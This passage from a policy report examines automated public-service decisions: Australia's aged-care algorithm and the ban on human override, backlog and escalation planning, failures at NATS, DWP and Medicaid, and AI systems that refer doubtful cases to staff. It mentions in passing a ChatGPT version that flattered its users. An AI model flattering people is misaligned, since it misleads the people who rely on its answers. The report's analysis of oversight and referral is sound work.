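Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of the cases they had finalised, and in 59% of the 224 cases where they either upheld or changed it. The second figure better shows what happens when a reviewer considers the substance of a case. Neither figure is an error rate for the tool. At the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 assessments a year, fewer than 1% of people asked for a review. The totals also combine cases where an assessor entered the wrong facts with cases where the facts were right but the result was wrong, and only the second kind are errors by the algorithm.

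### The Ombudsman's findings and the fight over the law

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and the other on a body to audit them. Orange City Life quotes his view that the department had not understood the legal framework it created "and may still not".

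The investigation's criticisms concern the law, the explanations and the checks around the algorithm. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people got wrong results.

SocialMag (2026) reports criticism that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease who sought more support and got a result giving them less. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had collected more than 150 examples of results it considered wrong. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the tool came into force, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. A weekly count of complaints by diagnosis might have led to an earlier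 announcement.

On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party opposed the bill, but *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised the government would introduce its own mechanism. Under the procedure announced that month, assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department. Anderson doubted that this would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He wanted delegates to be able to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" that recommendation, which does not commit it to act.

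The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, 14 months after the tool came into force. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November 2026, a Senate committee was still urging an immediate change in the law. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Until the law changes, an assessor who thinks a level is wrong can explain the result, help the person challenge it or, once the review route opens, refer it.

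### Should assessors be able to override the algorithm?

The government's main argument is fairness. Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20–25% of packages at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Regional differences in frailty are probably too small to explain a gap that large. Also, when families know an assessor can override freely, the more insistent ones may do better.

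Rae has also argued that the old system gave people too much. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), he points to $4 billion in unspent funds, which he attributes to past over-allocation. This is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider. When MPs asked Rae in November about a $1.4 billion underspend, he blamed a shortage of provider capacity.

The case for discretion starts with what the recorded facts leave out. A uniform rule treats two people the same if they give the same answers. Someone whose illness is progressing quickly may have the same scores today as someone whose condition has been stable for years, but need far more help by the time the funding arrives. Anderson's report includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's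 *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners called human oversight essential to protecting older people.

Whether an override would reduce errors depends on a number that nobody has measured. Let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that staff correct, and f the share of right results that staff make wrong. An override reduces the number of errors if:

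e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose assessors who can override an algorithm would correct 60% of its wrong results and spoil 5% of its right ones. If the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 results wrong, they fix 60 and spoil 45, which leaves 85 errors instead of 100. If it gets only 20 wrong, they fix 12 and spoil 49, which leaves 57 errors instead of 20. At these rates, overrides reduce errors only if the algorithm is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. This calculation counts all errors equally, although leaving a dying person without care is much worse than giving someone a few more hours of help than they need.

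Both sides could therefore be right about different groups of people. The algorithm may do better than assessors on ordinary cases but badly on rare, fast-moving illnesses. If so, letting assessors override it only for those illnesses would work better than banning overrides or allowing them in every case.

### Designs between a ban and a free override

The Senate's bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. As Aged Care Insite describes it, assessors could raise a result but not lower it. This would protect people from the worse kind of mistake, but families would have every reason to ask for a higher result, with no one having a reason to ask for a lower one. Raising 5,000 people by one level would cost between about $27 million and $100 million a year. More than 106,000 people were also waiting for their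 approved level of help in June 2026, so unless the government adds places, moving one person up the queue moves others down.

Requiring a written reason makes an override slower to use and possible to audit. An agency can also require evidence, as DWP does when it asks for payslips in a dispute over the payroll feed. Care needs are harder to document, but a specialist's letter about the expected course of a disease could serve a similar purpose.

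A second reviewer can protect the assessor from pressure, since the family is no longer talking to the person who decides. The best field evidence for this design comes from Allegheny County, where staff who screen reports of child abuse needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool's recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that, even with this requirement, they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. A modest obstacle therefore need not stop staff from using their judgement, though the study can't show how many more errors they would have caught without it.

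The Australian government has chosen referral, which protects consistency best because few people make the decisions. It is also the slowest design and the easiest to overload. If assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would have to decide about 40 cases every working day. Delay would do the most harm to people with fast-moving illnesses, who also most need an exception.

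Any of these designs also produces a warning signal. Suppose assessors normally disagree with 2% of results, but disagree with 12 of the first 40 for people with motor neurone disease. At the normal rate, 40 results would produce fewer than one disagreement, so within weeks the department would have good reason to examine the formula. Officials at the Senate hearing, however, could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

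An agency can collect that signal and keep results uniform by letting the algorithm's result stand and asking assessors to record, in one field, the level they would have chosen and why. Independent clinicians could then re-decide separate random samples of the disagreements and the agreements, which would give estimates of e, c and f. Australia could have started doing this on the first day under the existing law.

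The number of overrides is a useful signal of the algorithm's errors only if staff can disagree with it without penalty. The department monitors overrides to find assessors who depart from its guidance, which would tend to lower the count whether or not the algorithm improved.

### What staff need in order to act

An assessor who gets an odd result first has to know where it came from. A delegate can request a correction to a mistyped answer within 42 days, but there is no remedy for a flaw in the formula. In October 2025 an official emailed colleagues that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but also noted that the Rules left out the equations for the compounding factors. A year later Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, since even a simple formula is opaque to people who can't see it. The department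 published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

Staff need both the authority to act and a working control in the software, and an agency can easily supply one without the other. Aged care assessors have an override button but are not allowed to use it to change a home support level. Officials in the Targeted Compliance Framework had legal authority but no working control. A legal review of the framework alone, or a software test of the aged care system alone, would not have shown whether staff could change a decision.

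When staff have neither, they may change the facts they enter instead, as Colorado's caseworkers did. Australian assessors still control what they enter, so one who is sure that a level is too low could rate the person's ability to bathe lower than they otherwise would. There is no public evidence that assessors do this, but the ban gives them a motive. A hidden adjustment is worse than an open override because it brings back the old inconsistency and also corrupts the data that the department would use to improve the algorithm.

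Lack of time also discourages staff from challenging results. If accepting a result takes one click and challenging it takes a 40-minute report, an assessor with another visit that afternoon will challenge only extreme cases. The number of challenges therefore depends partly on how busy staff are.

### Blame without control

Assessors can also take the blame for results they could not change. Pugh told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". A careless assessment will produce a bad result, but this doesn't explain why an accurate assessment would lead to the wrong level. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of missing the point by blaming assessors for the tool's mistakes.

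The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person in this position takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a control panel light had led them to think an open valve was closed.

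Restoring the override would not necessarily take assessors out of that position. If they could change any result but could not see the formula, had little time and had a manager who questioned every change, most wrong results would still go through, and the blame could shift to them, as Green warns. Staff therefore need protection from blame when they override a result in good faith and turn out to be wrong, and also when they accept a result they had no practical way to check.

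According to UA.News, Anderson found in his report that the department had not made sure that the contracted assessment organisations met their quality-control obligations, or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The case for the override, which Anderson supports, is weaker if the assessors using clinical judgement may not be qualified. The department could check their qualifications first, since that is a much smaller job than rewriting the law.

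### Correcting one case and stopping the process

Overriding the algorithm's result in one case does not change its formula, so if the algorithm underrates the needs of everyone with a certain disease, people whose assessors miss the problem still get too little help.

The pathway for motor neurone disease was a different kind of remedy because it changed how a whole group was handled. No assessor could have ordered that change. It needed a minister, who acted after months of complaints, press reports and questions in Parliament. The pathway covers only one diagnosis, so people with other fast-moving illnesses have to wait for someone to recognise a pattern in their cases.

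An agency can let front-line staff pause part of an automated process without letting them switch it off. For example, once five assessors in different offices have reported the same problem, the agency could hold back automatic results for a group of cases until a named official has looked at the files. New Zealand's staff questioned the lost winter payments within two days but had no way to trigger such a hold.

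The safe state is harder to choose here than for a suspended benefit. An older person waiting for a first home care package has no earlier payment to continue, so pausing the algorithm would leave them with nothing. It would be safer to treat the level of care the algorithm assigns as a minimum, grant it immediately, and let a clinician raise it later, but the department would need to have clinicians available.

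## When there are too few staff to take over by hand

A manual fallback works only if enough trained people are free to do the work. Suppose a service decides 10,000 cases a day and has 40 staff who can each review eight a day. If the software stopped completely, they could handle 320 cases a day, or 3.2% of the total, and the agency would need 1,250 people to decide every case by hand. Even a fault that affects only 5% of cases would send staff 500 cases a day, 180 more than they can review.

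### How a backlog grows

Two formulas describe what happens next:

backlog = (cases arriving per day − cases reviewed per day) × days until the fix

days to clear = backlog ÷ spare reviews per day after the fix

If the 40 staff work on nothing else, the backlog grows by 180 people a day. After ten working days, 1,800 people are waiting, and the team needs about six days to clear the backlog once engineers have fixed the fault.

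Now suppose the team has 280 other cases a day, or seven per person. During the fault, 780 cases arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 460 a day. After the fix, the team can review only 40 cases from the backlog each day.

| Working days until the fix | Backlog if staff are free | Days to clear | Backlog if staff have 280 other cases a day | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 3 | 2,300 | 58 |
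| 10 | 1,800 | 6 | 4,600 | 115 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 11 | 9,200 | 230 |

A two-week fault therefore causes more than five months of delays. If staff take cases in order, no one waits that long. Someone who joins the queue on the tenth day waits about 14 working days. But everyone who arrives later queues behind them, including people the fault never affected.

Waiting times rise steeply as staff approach full use, because what clears a queue is the time they have left over. For one officer whose cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait, where u is the share of the officer's time that is already taken:

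average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

| Share of time taken | Average wait for one officer, one-hour cases | Days for the team of 40 to clear 1,800 extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 28 |
| 90% | 9 hours | 56 |
| 95% | 19 hours | 113 |
| 99% | 99 hours | 563 |

On ordinary days, a team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a lone officer, because whoever is free takes the next case. Even if staff were busy 95% of the time, the average wait for the team of 40 would be only about 20 minutes. A manager who cuts spare time from 20% to 5% may therefore see no harm for years, then find that recovering from a fault takes four times as long.

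### Flight plans typed by hand

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans failed at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. The software typically handled 800 plans an hour at busy times. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour by hand, according to an independent panel's report to the Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

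The failure began with one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and found the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. It matched the code to Devil's Lake, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software then shut itself down to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

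Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it needed updating as aircraft changed speed and route. Staff could type in only a limited number of updates, so they made them for flights already in the air. NATS restricted departures to what staff could handle, allowing 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60, and then 30 from 13:00. The panel heard of no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. Delays and cancellations affected more than 700,000 passengers.

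NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity in the busiest seven months would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that hiring them wasn't justified. It put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so even if the extra staff had prevented all of it, they would have paid for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years.

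Faster escalation would have cost much less than keeping enough staff to take over by hand. The software raised an alarm immediately, at 08:32. The on-call engineer tried to help remotely from home and reached the site at 11:47. NATS called its design expert at 11:53 and reached the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Nobody had overall charge of the incident, and the engineers followed a protocol that escalated the problem one level of expertise at a time.

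They had also kept restarting the system, but the same plan stayed first in the queue and shut it down each time. Removing that plan from the queue fixed the problem. The panel thought the software should have been able to set such a plan aside. NATS replied that the software couldn't distinguish one bad plan from many. A limit could address that objection. For example, the software could set aside up to three plans an hour and stop at the fourth, though any later amendments to those plans would have to wait with them.

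### Half the alerts on Carer's Allowance

DWP deliberately operated with too few reviewers for years. In 2024–25, Carer's Allowance paid £81.90 a week to people who spent at least 35 hours a week looking after someone and earned no more than £151 a week. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment. Since 2018, software has alerted DWP when payroll data show that a carer has earned more than the limit. Staff have to check each case because carers can deduct some expenses from their earnings.

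In 2022–23, DWP received about 1.9 million alerts and prioritised 386,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024). Grouping these by person produced 107,500 cases. The equivalent of 64 full-time staff investigated 50,000 of the cases and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600. The system deleted cases that staff had not investigated within 187 days, by which time a carer over the limit could owe almost £2,200.

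At the same pace, about 138 staff could have checked every case, for roughly £2.5 million more a year. DWP estimated that the checks saved almost £16 for every £1 they cost in 2023–24, but government auditors found that it had set staffing to meet a savings target, and that checking half the alerts was enough to meet it. "We were only funded for 50%, and we were doing 50%," its top official, Peter Schofield, told MPs in January 2026, according to a transcript from Beyond the Vote (2026). He said DWP now had the money to check every alert and was doing so within days.

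The total that carers owed rose from £150 million in 2018–19 to £253 million in 2021–22 and then levelled off. Not all of this debt came from earnings. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, so checking half the cases caught many debts sooner than the very limited checks before it.

The order of the queue made the shortage worse. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*, explains that the software ranked alerts by how likely they were to change an award, but ignored how far a carer's pay exceeded the limit. Each new alert about the same carer restarted the 187 days, so a case could stay in the queue without reaching the top, and one stayed for more than five years. The system also gave caseworkers one alert at a time, so they could not deal with similar ones together. When DWP raised the share of alerts it processed to 76%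 in 2024–25, the proportion that revealed an overpayment hardly changed. Sayce points out that it should have fallen if the software had been picking out the best cases.

From April 2015 to September 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not accurately reflect the law, according to the department's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. Extra staff following that guidance would have issued more wrong debts. DWP is now reviewing over 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers.

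Finding all the affected cases will take around two years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Yet the minister Stephen Timms said in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) that DWP already has the information it needs in the vast majority of cases. Meanwhile, DWP went on demanding repayment. In March 2026 a committee of MPs asked whether it had compared the cost of continuing with the cost of a pause, according to Beyond the Vote. The campaigning site Benefits and Work counts 22,500 new overpayment notices since the Sayce review came out, in *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*. Many of those notices may be correct, but DWP could have held back the ones that depended on averaged earnings.

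### Half a million people reinstated in bulk

American officials ordered a pause when they found a shared error in Medicaid. In 2023 states were again checking everyone's eligibility after suspending most removals during the pandemic. In September, 7.26 million people were due for renewal, and states renewed 2.45 million of them automatically from data they already held, according to the *National Summary of Outcomes of Medicaid and CHIP Unwinding-Related Renewals* (2023) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. People whom the software could not renew generally had to return a form or lose their coverage.

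HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* describes a programming error that made many states' software apply the automatic Medicaid renewal check to the family instead of to each person. Children often qualify at family incomes too high for their parents to qualify. A state could therefore have the data to renew a child's coverage and still end it because a parent had not sent back a form.

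CMS wrote to every state on 30 August, and by 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported the fault (CMS, *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*, 2023). They had to stop removing affected people over missing paperwork unless they could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault. CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. The number varied widely by state, from up to 4,000 in Wisconsin (WPR, *4K Wisconsinites who lost Medicaid coverage will be reinstated*) to more than 100,000 each in Nevada and Pennsylvania (Becker's, *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*).

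The pause could begin before the repair, which a CMS official said might take states several months, according to America's Essential Hospitals. It could also begin before anyone read the files, since the hypothetical team of 40 would need more than six years to review 500,000 of them.

The 500,000 figure was a preliminary estimate of how many people were due to regain coverage, and it came from CMS's account of its own success. States had been able to remove people again since April, so some families may have gone months without coverage. Reinstatement can pay their old bills, but they would still have missed any appointments that parents cancelled.

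### Measures that don't need a decision on each case

The Medicaid pause held back adverse decisions but let renewals continue, which is usually the best safe state for a benefit. The agency keeps paying people and approving new claims, but issues no suspensions, cuts or debts that depend on the suspect rule or data. If the fault is in the approvals, it can pay a provisional amount. It should still act on individual evidence, such as a registered death, or fraudsters could exploit the hold.

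Continuing to pay can do harm. With Carer's Allowance, DWP kept paying carers while alerts waited in a queue, then asked for all the money back. A safe state therefore needs an end date and a message to the people affected, and the agency must decide in advance what it will write off. The message can be cheap. Between July and September 2024, DWP texted more than 3,500 carers when an alert suggested they had earned too much. Nearly 2,000 responded, and DWP identified about 2,500 overpayments, the National Audit Office reported. That rate of overpayments is much higher than in the ordinary queue, although DWP may have texted people whose cases were clearer.

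An agency can undo decisions in bulk by using a database query to find everyone affected. New Zealand's ministry restored the winter payments within two days, but had to read about 51,000 files to sort out its backlog because its records did not distinguish the two kinds of suspension. A query can also shorten a queue. DWP once cut about 850,000 paper alerts about carers' National Insurance records to about 87,000 by removing those that made no difference to anyone. But Sayce could not establish the basis for that sift, and a careless one can leave out people who need help.

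Engineers can sometimes return to the last version of the software that worked properly. In June 2024 NATS discovered that its 2018 version would have passed the Los Angeles flight plan to staff and kept running. The manufacturer had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021. Nobody knew this on the day of the failure, and going back would have undone the airspace change that the rewrite was meant to support. An old version of a benefit system may apply a law that parliament has since changed, so the agency needs to record which versions are still lawful.

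A weekly cap limits the damage before anyone has noticed a fault. The agency can derive the cap from its staffing:

weekly cap = spare reviews per week × weeks allowed for rechecking ÷ weeks a fault may run

The team with 40 spare reviews a day can do 200 a week, or 2,400 in 12 weeks. If a fault could run for six weeks and the agency wants to recheck everyone within 12, it should suspend no more than 2,400 ÷ 6, or 400, people a week. The cap should not apply to decisions on new claims, because applicants also get no money while they wait for an answer.

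The same reasoning applies to introducing a new system in stages. If errors take six weeks to show, a service that starts with 50 cases a week, as HMRC did when it resumed its Child Benefit checks, exposes 300 people to possible errors before any show, compared with 30,000 people at 5,000 cases a week.

### Trading halts and gradual software releases

Stock exchanges halt trading at fixed thresholds, so a halt doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it. In the United States, trading in all shares generally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. An agency can set fixed thresholds too, so that a junior official doesn't have to justify a halt while managers are asking about targets.

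The rest of the trading-halt model applies less well to public services. Everyone can see a share price immediately, but a wrong benefit suspension may look like a correct one for weeks. Trading resumes automatically because the pause is meant to calm the market. A 15-minute pause doesn't correct a faulty rule, so a named person should have to approve the restart. Above all, someone who needs a benefit payment for today's rent can't wait until tomorrow, whereas a trader usually can.

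Technology companies often give a new version of their software to a small share of users, compare their error rates with everyone else's, and then extend the release or withdraw it. Crashes show up within minutes, so each stage can be short, but a benefit agency has to make each stage last at least as long as errors take to appear. Withdrawing the software doesn't cancel the letters and debts it has already issued. A new entitlement often has to start for everyone on the same day, so staging suits fraud checks and reviews better than changes in the law.

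### The price of a false halt

Holding suspensions means paying some people who aren't entitled. Let w be the share of the held decisions that are wrong, and let h be the number of pounds the agency would accept paying in error to avoid wrongly withholding one pound. If the payments are of similar size, holding is better when:

h > (1 − w) ÷ w

If 2% of the suspensions are wrong, h has to exceed 49, and few finance ministries would agree to that. At 10% it has to exceed 9, and at 40% only 1.5. In HMRC's rollout, about 60% of the suspended families were eligible, so a hold would have been justified even if a pound wrongly paid mattered as much as a pound wrongly withheld. The threshold falls further if the agency can recover some of the money, though claimants then have to repay it, as carers did.

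Staff shortages prolong reviews, which increases the money wrongly withheld if an agency leaves suspensions in place, or wrongly paid if it reverses them. Suppose an agency has suspended payments of £100 a week to each of 5,000 people, and 40% of the suspensions are wrong. If 40 staff work only on these cases, they finish in about 16 working days, and the average person waits about eight. Leaving the suspensions in place during the review withholds about £320,000 from eligible people, while reversing them all pays about £480,000 to ineligible people. If staff can fit in only 40 reviews a day around their other work, the review takes 125 working days, and these amounts rise to £2.5 million and £3.75 million.

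An agency that halted at every alarm would also halt too often. The 200 office charts described earlier would give about 28 false alarms a year, and a three-day national halt for each would add up to 84 days. An alarm should therefore trigger a short, narrow hold while staff check a sample and use the results to decide whether to extend the hold.

### A worked escalation plan

The plan below is for the service with 10,000 cases a day and 40 reviewers. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a real agency would set them from its own records. At every level, payments continue at the last trusted amount.

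| Trigger | Who is told, and when | What they are told | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank entries in a data file triple, or suspensions reach the cap of 400 a week | Duty officer, at once, by an automatic message | The file or rule, and the number of cases | The software has already held the suspensions; the officer can extend the hold to two working days |
| Five staff in different offices report the same problem in a week, or a chart passes its limit | Duty officer, within an hour | The problem code, what the cases share, and a list of them | Suspensions and debts for that group, for two working days |
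| At least 5 of 50 sampled files are wrong, or a hold is about to expire without an answer | Head of operations and the supplier's engineer, within an hour | The sample result, the likely number of people, and the time of the next payment run | All suspensions and debts from that rule or data source, until further notice |
| At least 10 of 50 are wrong, or more than 1,000 people are affected | The senior official responsible for the service, the same day | All of the above, plus the cost of holding and of not holding | Every automated adverse decision; this official can also order a bulk reversal or a return to an earlier version |

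Only the senior official can approve a restart, and must do so in writing after staff have checked 50 new results and found no trace of the fault. If the fault still affected 10% of cases, the chance of missing it in all 50 results would be about 1 in 200.

The threshold of 5 errors in a weekly sample of 50 decisions works well for serious faults. If 2% of decisions are normally wrong, the sample would reach the threshold by chance in about one week in 310. A fault that made 20% of decisions wrong would reach it in 98% of weeks, but one that made 10% wrong would do so in only 57%. The agency needs a larger sample to detect smaller faults reliably.

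Suppose a payroll provider's file arrives garbled on a Monday, and 500 claims a day appear to have no wages. The software holds the suspensions and alerts the duty officer. On Tuesday seven reviewers read 50 files and find 45 wrong, so the head of operations, the supplier and the senior official hear about the problem that afternoon. On Wednesday the provider sends a clean file, and engineers rerun the 1,500 claims. Nobody loses a payment, and staff read 50 files instead of 1,500.

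A misread law would take longer to find, because the data would look normal. If five offices took three weeks to report the same problem, the cap would have limited the suspensions to 1,200 by then. The duty officer could hold new suspensions that day. Once the sample came back, the senior official could restore all 1,200 payments with one query.

In the table, the agency tells the supplier at the third level, before exhausting its own expertise, because NATS lost four hours by waiting until it had exhausted its own. Smaller obstacles matter too, such as NATS's difficulty verifying its on-call engineer's password on the day of the air traffic failure. The Civil Aviation Authority panel recommended regular rehearsals, and an agency could hold one on a public holiday, with the duty officer's deputy in charge.

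## Tests of AI systems that refer doubtful cases to people

Under the escalation plan, reviewers open files only after an alarm. An agency can also have its software send them doubtful cases every day and decide the rest itself, an arrangement called selective referral. Selective referral suits language models and AI agents because engineers can get a confidence score for each answer.

### Governments that already use language models

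Most of these services only give information. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which opened to all users of the government's app in spring 2026, answers questions from official guidance. America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, does much the same for now, but the US government plans to let people enrol in Medicare through it next year, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. An executive order makes it the single online entry point for the federal services it covers. The Philippines also added an assistant to its national app in September, as *Government launches AI on eGovPH superapp* (2026) reports. South Korea's assistant also recommends benefits and links to the application. In a pilot from March to June 2026, 54.9% of its users applied for something it had suggested, according to ministry figures in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure*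 (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant.

Ukraine's Diia.AI completes some services itself. It issues income and residency certificates in a chat and sends people links to pay their traffic fines, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). *Diia.AI on mobile* describes the agent as an open test version. By March 2026 it had issued more than 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. In January 2026 the British government announced an agent for jobseekers, built with the AI company Anthropic, and expected a pilot later that year (DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*).

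According to their governments, none of these systems refuses, suspends or cuts benefits. Evidence on adverse decisions by language models therefore comes mainly from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The American, Philippine and Ukrainian services all run at least partly on Google's Gemini, so a flaw in that model could affect people in all three countries.

### How the errors differ from those of a fixed rule

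A language model, unlike a fixed rule, may answer Ana differently depending on how she phrases her question. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports this effect in tests that included questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits. For its legal questions, the study chose the American city where each model wavered most between yes and no, so it is better evidence that wording can change an answer than of how often it does.

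Answers can also vary from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that some chatbots gave outdated figures as current or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

One mistake by an agent can also lead to others. If it misreads the date on Ana's payslip, it may then change her record, calculate an overpayment and send her a demand. Suppose each case takes 15 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and no later step corrects an earlier one. About 14% of cases would then contain at least one error.

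Finally, a supplier can suddenly change the model for everyone, as OpenAI did with the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. An agency can reduce this risk by specifying an exact version. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published in October 2025, names the version of Anthropic's Claude that the service used in a trial. Before switching, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Besides comparing overall accuracy, staff need to read the cases where the two versions disagree, because the new version could make 250 wrong decisions instead of 300 and still get 200 cases wrong that the old one got right.

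Agencies may have no routine for checking an AI system after they approve it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, who described oversight as a series of approvals. A new project, a new kind of data or a new feature prompted a check, but oversight did not generally continue afterwards. A supplier's update might not prompt a check. The officials had all taken a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may know more about AI than most of their colleagues.

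### How many cases can staff take?

Three quantities describe a system that refers cases:

coverage = cases the system decides ÷ all cases

referral rate = cases it passes to staff ÷ all cases = 1 − coverage

error rate among kept cases = wrong decisions it makes ÷ cases it decides

The agency sets a confidence threshold, and the system refers every case below it. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the share of cases the system handles itself and the error rate among them. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one way to choose the threshold. The model gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the researchers correct, or calibrate, that score using past cases with known answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The researchers then look for a threshold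 that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit.

The earlier service has 10,000 cases a day and 40 reviewers, who can each read eight a day. Suppose the model would get 300 of the 10,000 cases wrong if it decided them all, and that its confidence is generally lower in those 300.

| Threshold | Cases referred | Coverage | Wrong decisions among kept cases | Error rate among kept cases | Reviewers needed |
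|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 300 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 320 | 96.8% | 180 | 1.9% | 40 |
| 90% | 800 | 92% | 110 | 1.2% | 100 |
| 95% | 1,600 | 84% | 50 | 0.6% | 200 |
| 99% | 3,200 | 68% | 10 | 0.1% | 400 |

With 40 reviewers, the agency can't set the threshold above 80%, whatever error rate it has promised. An error rate below 1% would require between 100 and 200 reviewers.

The reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct 60% of the 120 wrong answers that reach them, 48 remain, and the service still makes 228 wrong decisions a day, only about a quarter fewer than with no referral. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a referral rate alone can't show whether a system is fit to use, and that developers should test the model and its human reviewers together.

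An agency short of staff might instead refer the 320 cases with the lowest confidence scores each day, however low or high those scores are. That keeps the queue steady but can hide a sudden rise in doubtful cases. If a garbled file pushes 1,000 extra cases below a fixed threshold, they all go to staff, and the jump in referrals shows that something has changed, whereas a fixed quota lets the software decide most of them. It would be safer to keep the threshold and delay any adverse decisions that staff don't have time to review.

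### When the model is wrong and confident

Selective referral works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. That is plausible for blurred documents and unusual families, but much less so for an error shared by many cases. If parliament changes a rule and the model still applies the old one, it may be confident in every affected case.

Suppose such a change makes 500 more decisions a day wrong, all with confidence above 99%. Referrals stay at 320, while wrong decisions among the cases the system keeps rise from 180 to 680. Even 400 reviewers working with a 99% threshold would see none of the extra 500. Calibration on past cases doesn't help, because the model's answers were right under the old law.

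The agency can find the fault by having staff re-decide some of the cases the model is most confident about. In this example, about 7.5% of the decisions above 99% confidence are now wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain about four errors, and the chance of finding none is about 2%. Taking those 50 reviews from the daily 320 would let through fewer than 20 additional wrong decisions among the doubtful cases, a small number compared with the 500 people the fault affects each day.

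### Eleven insurance appeals

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) tested whether systems could send their own wrong decisions to people. It used 11 appeals against American health insurers' refusals to approve a treatment in advance. Each system had to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part or send the case back.

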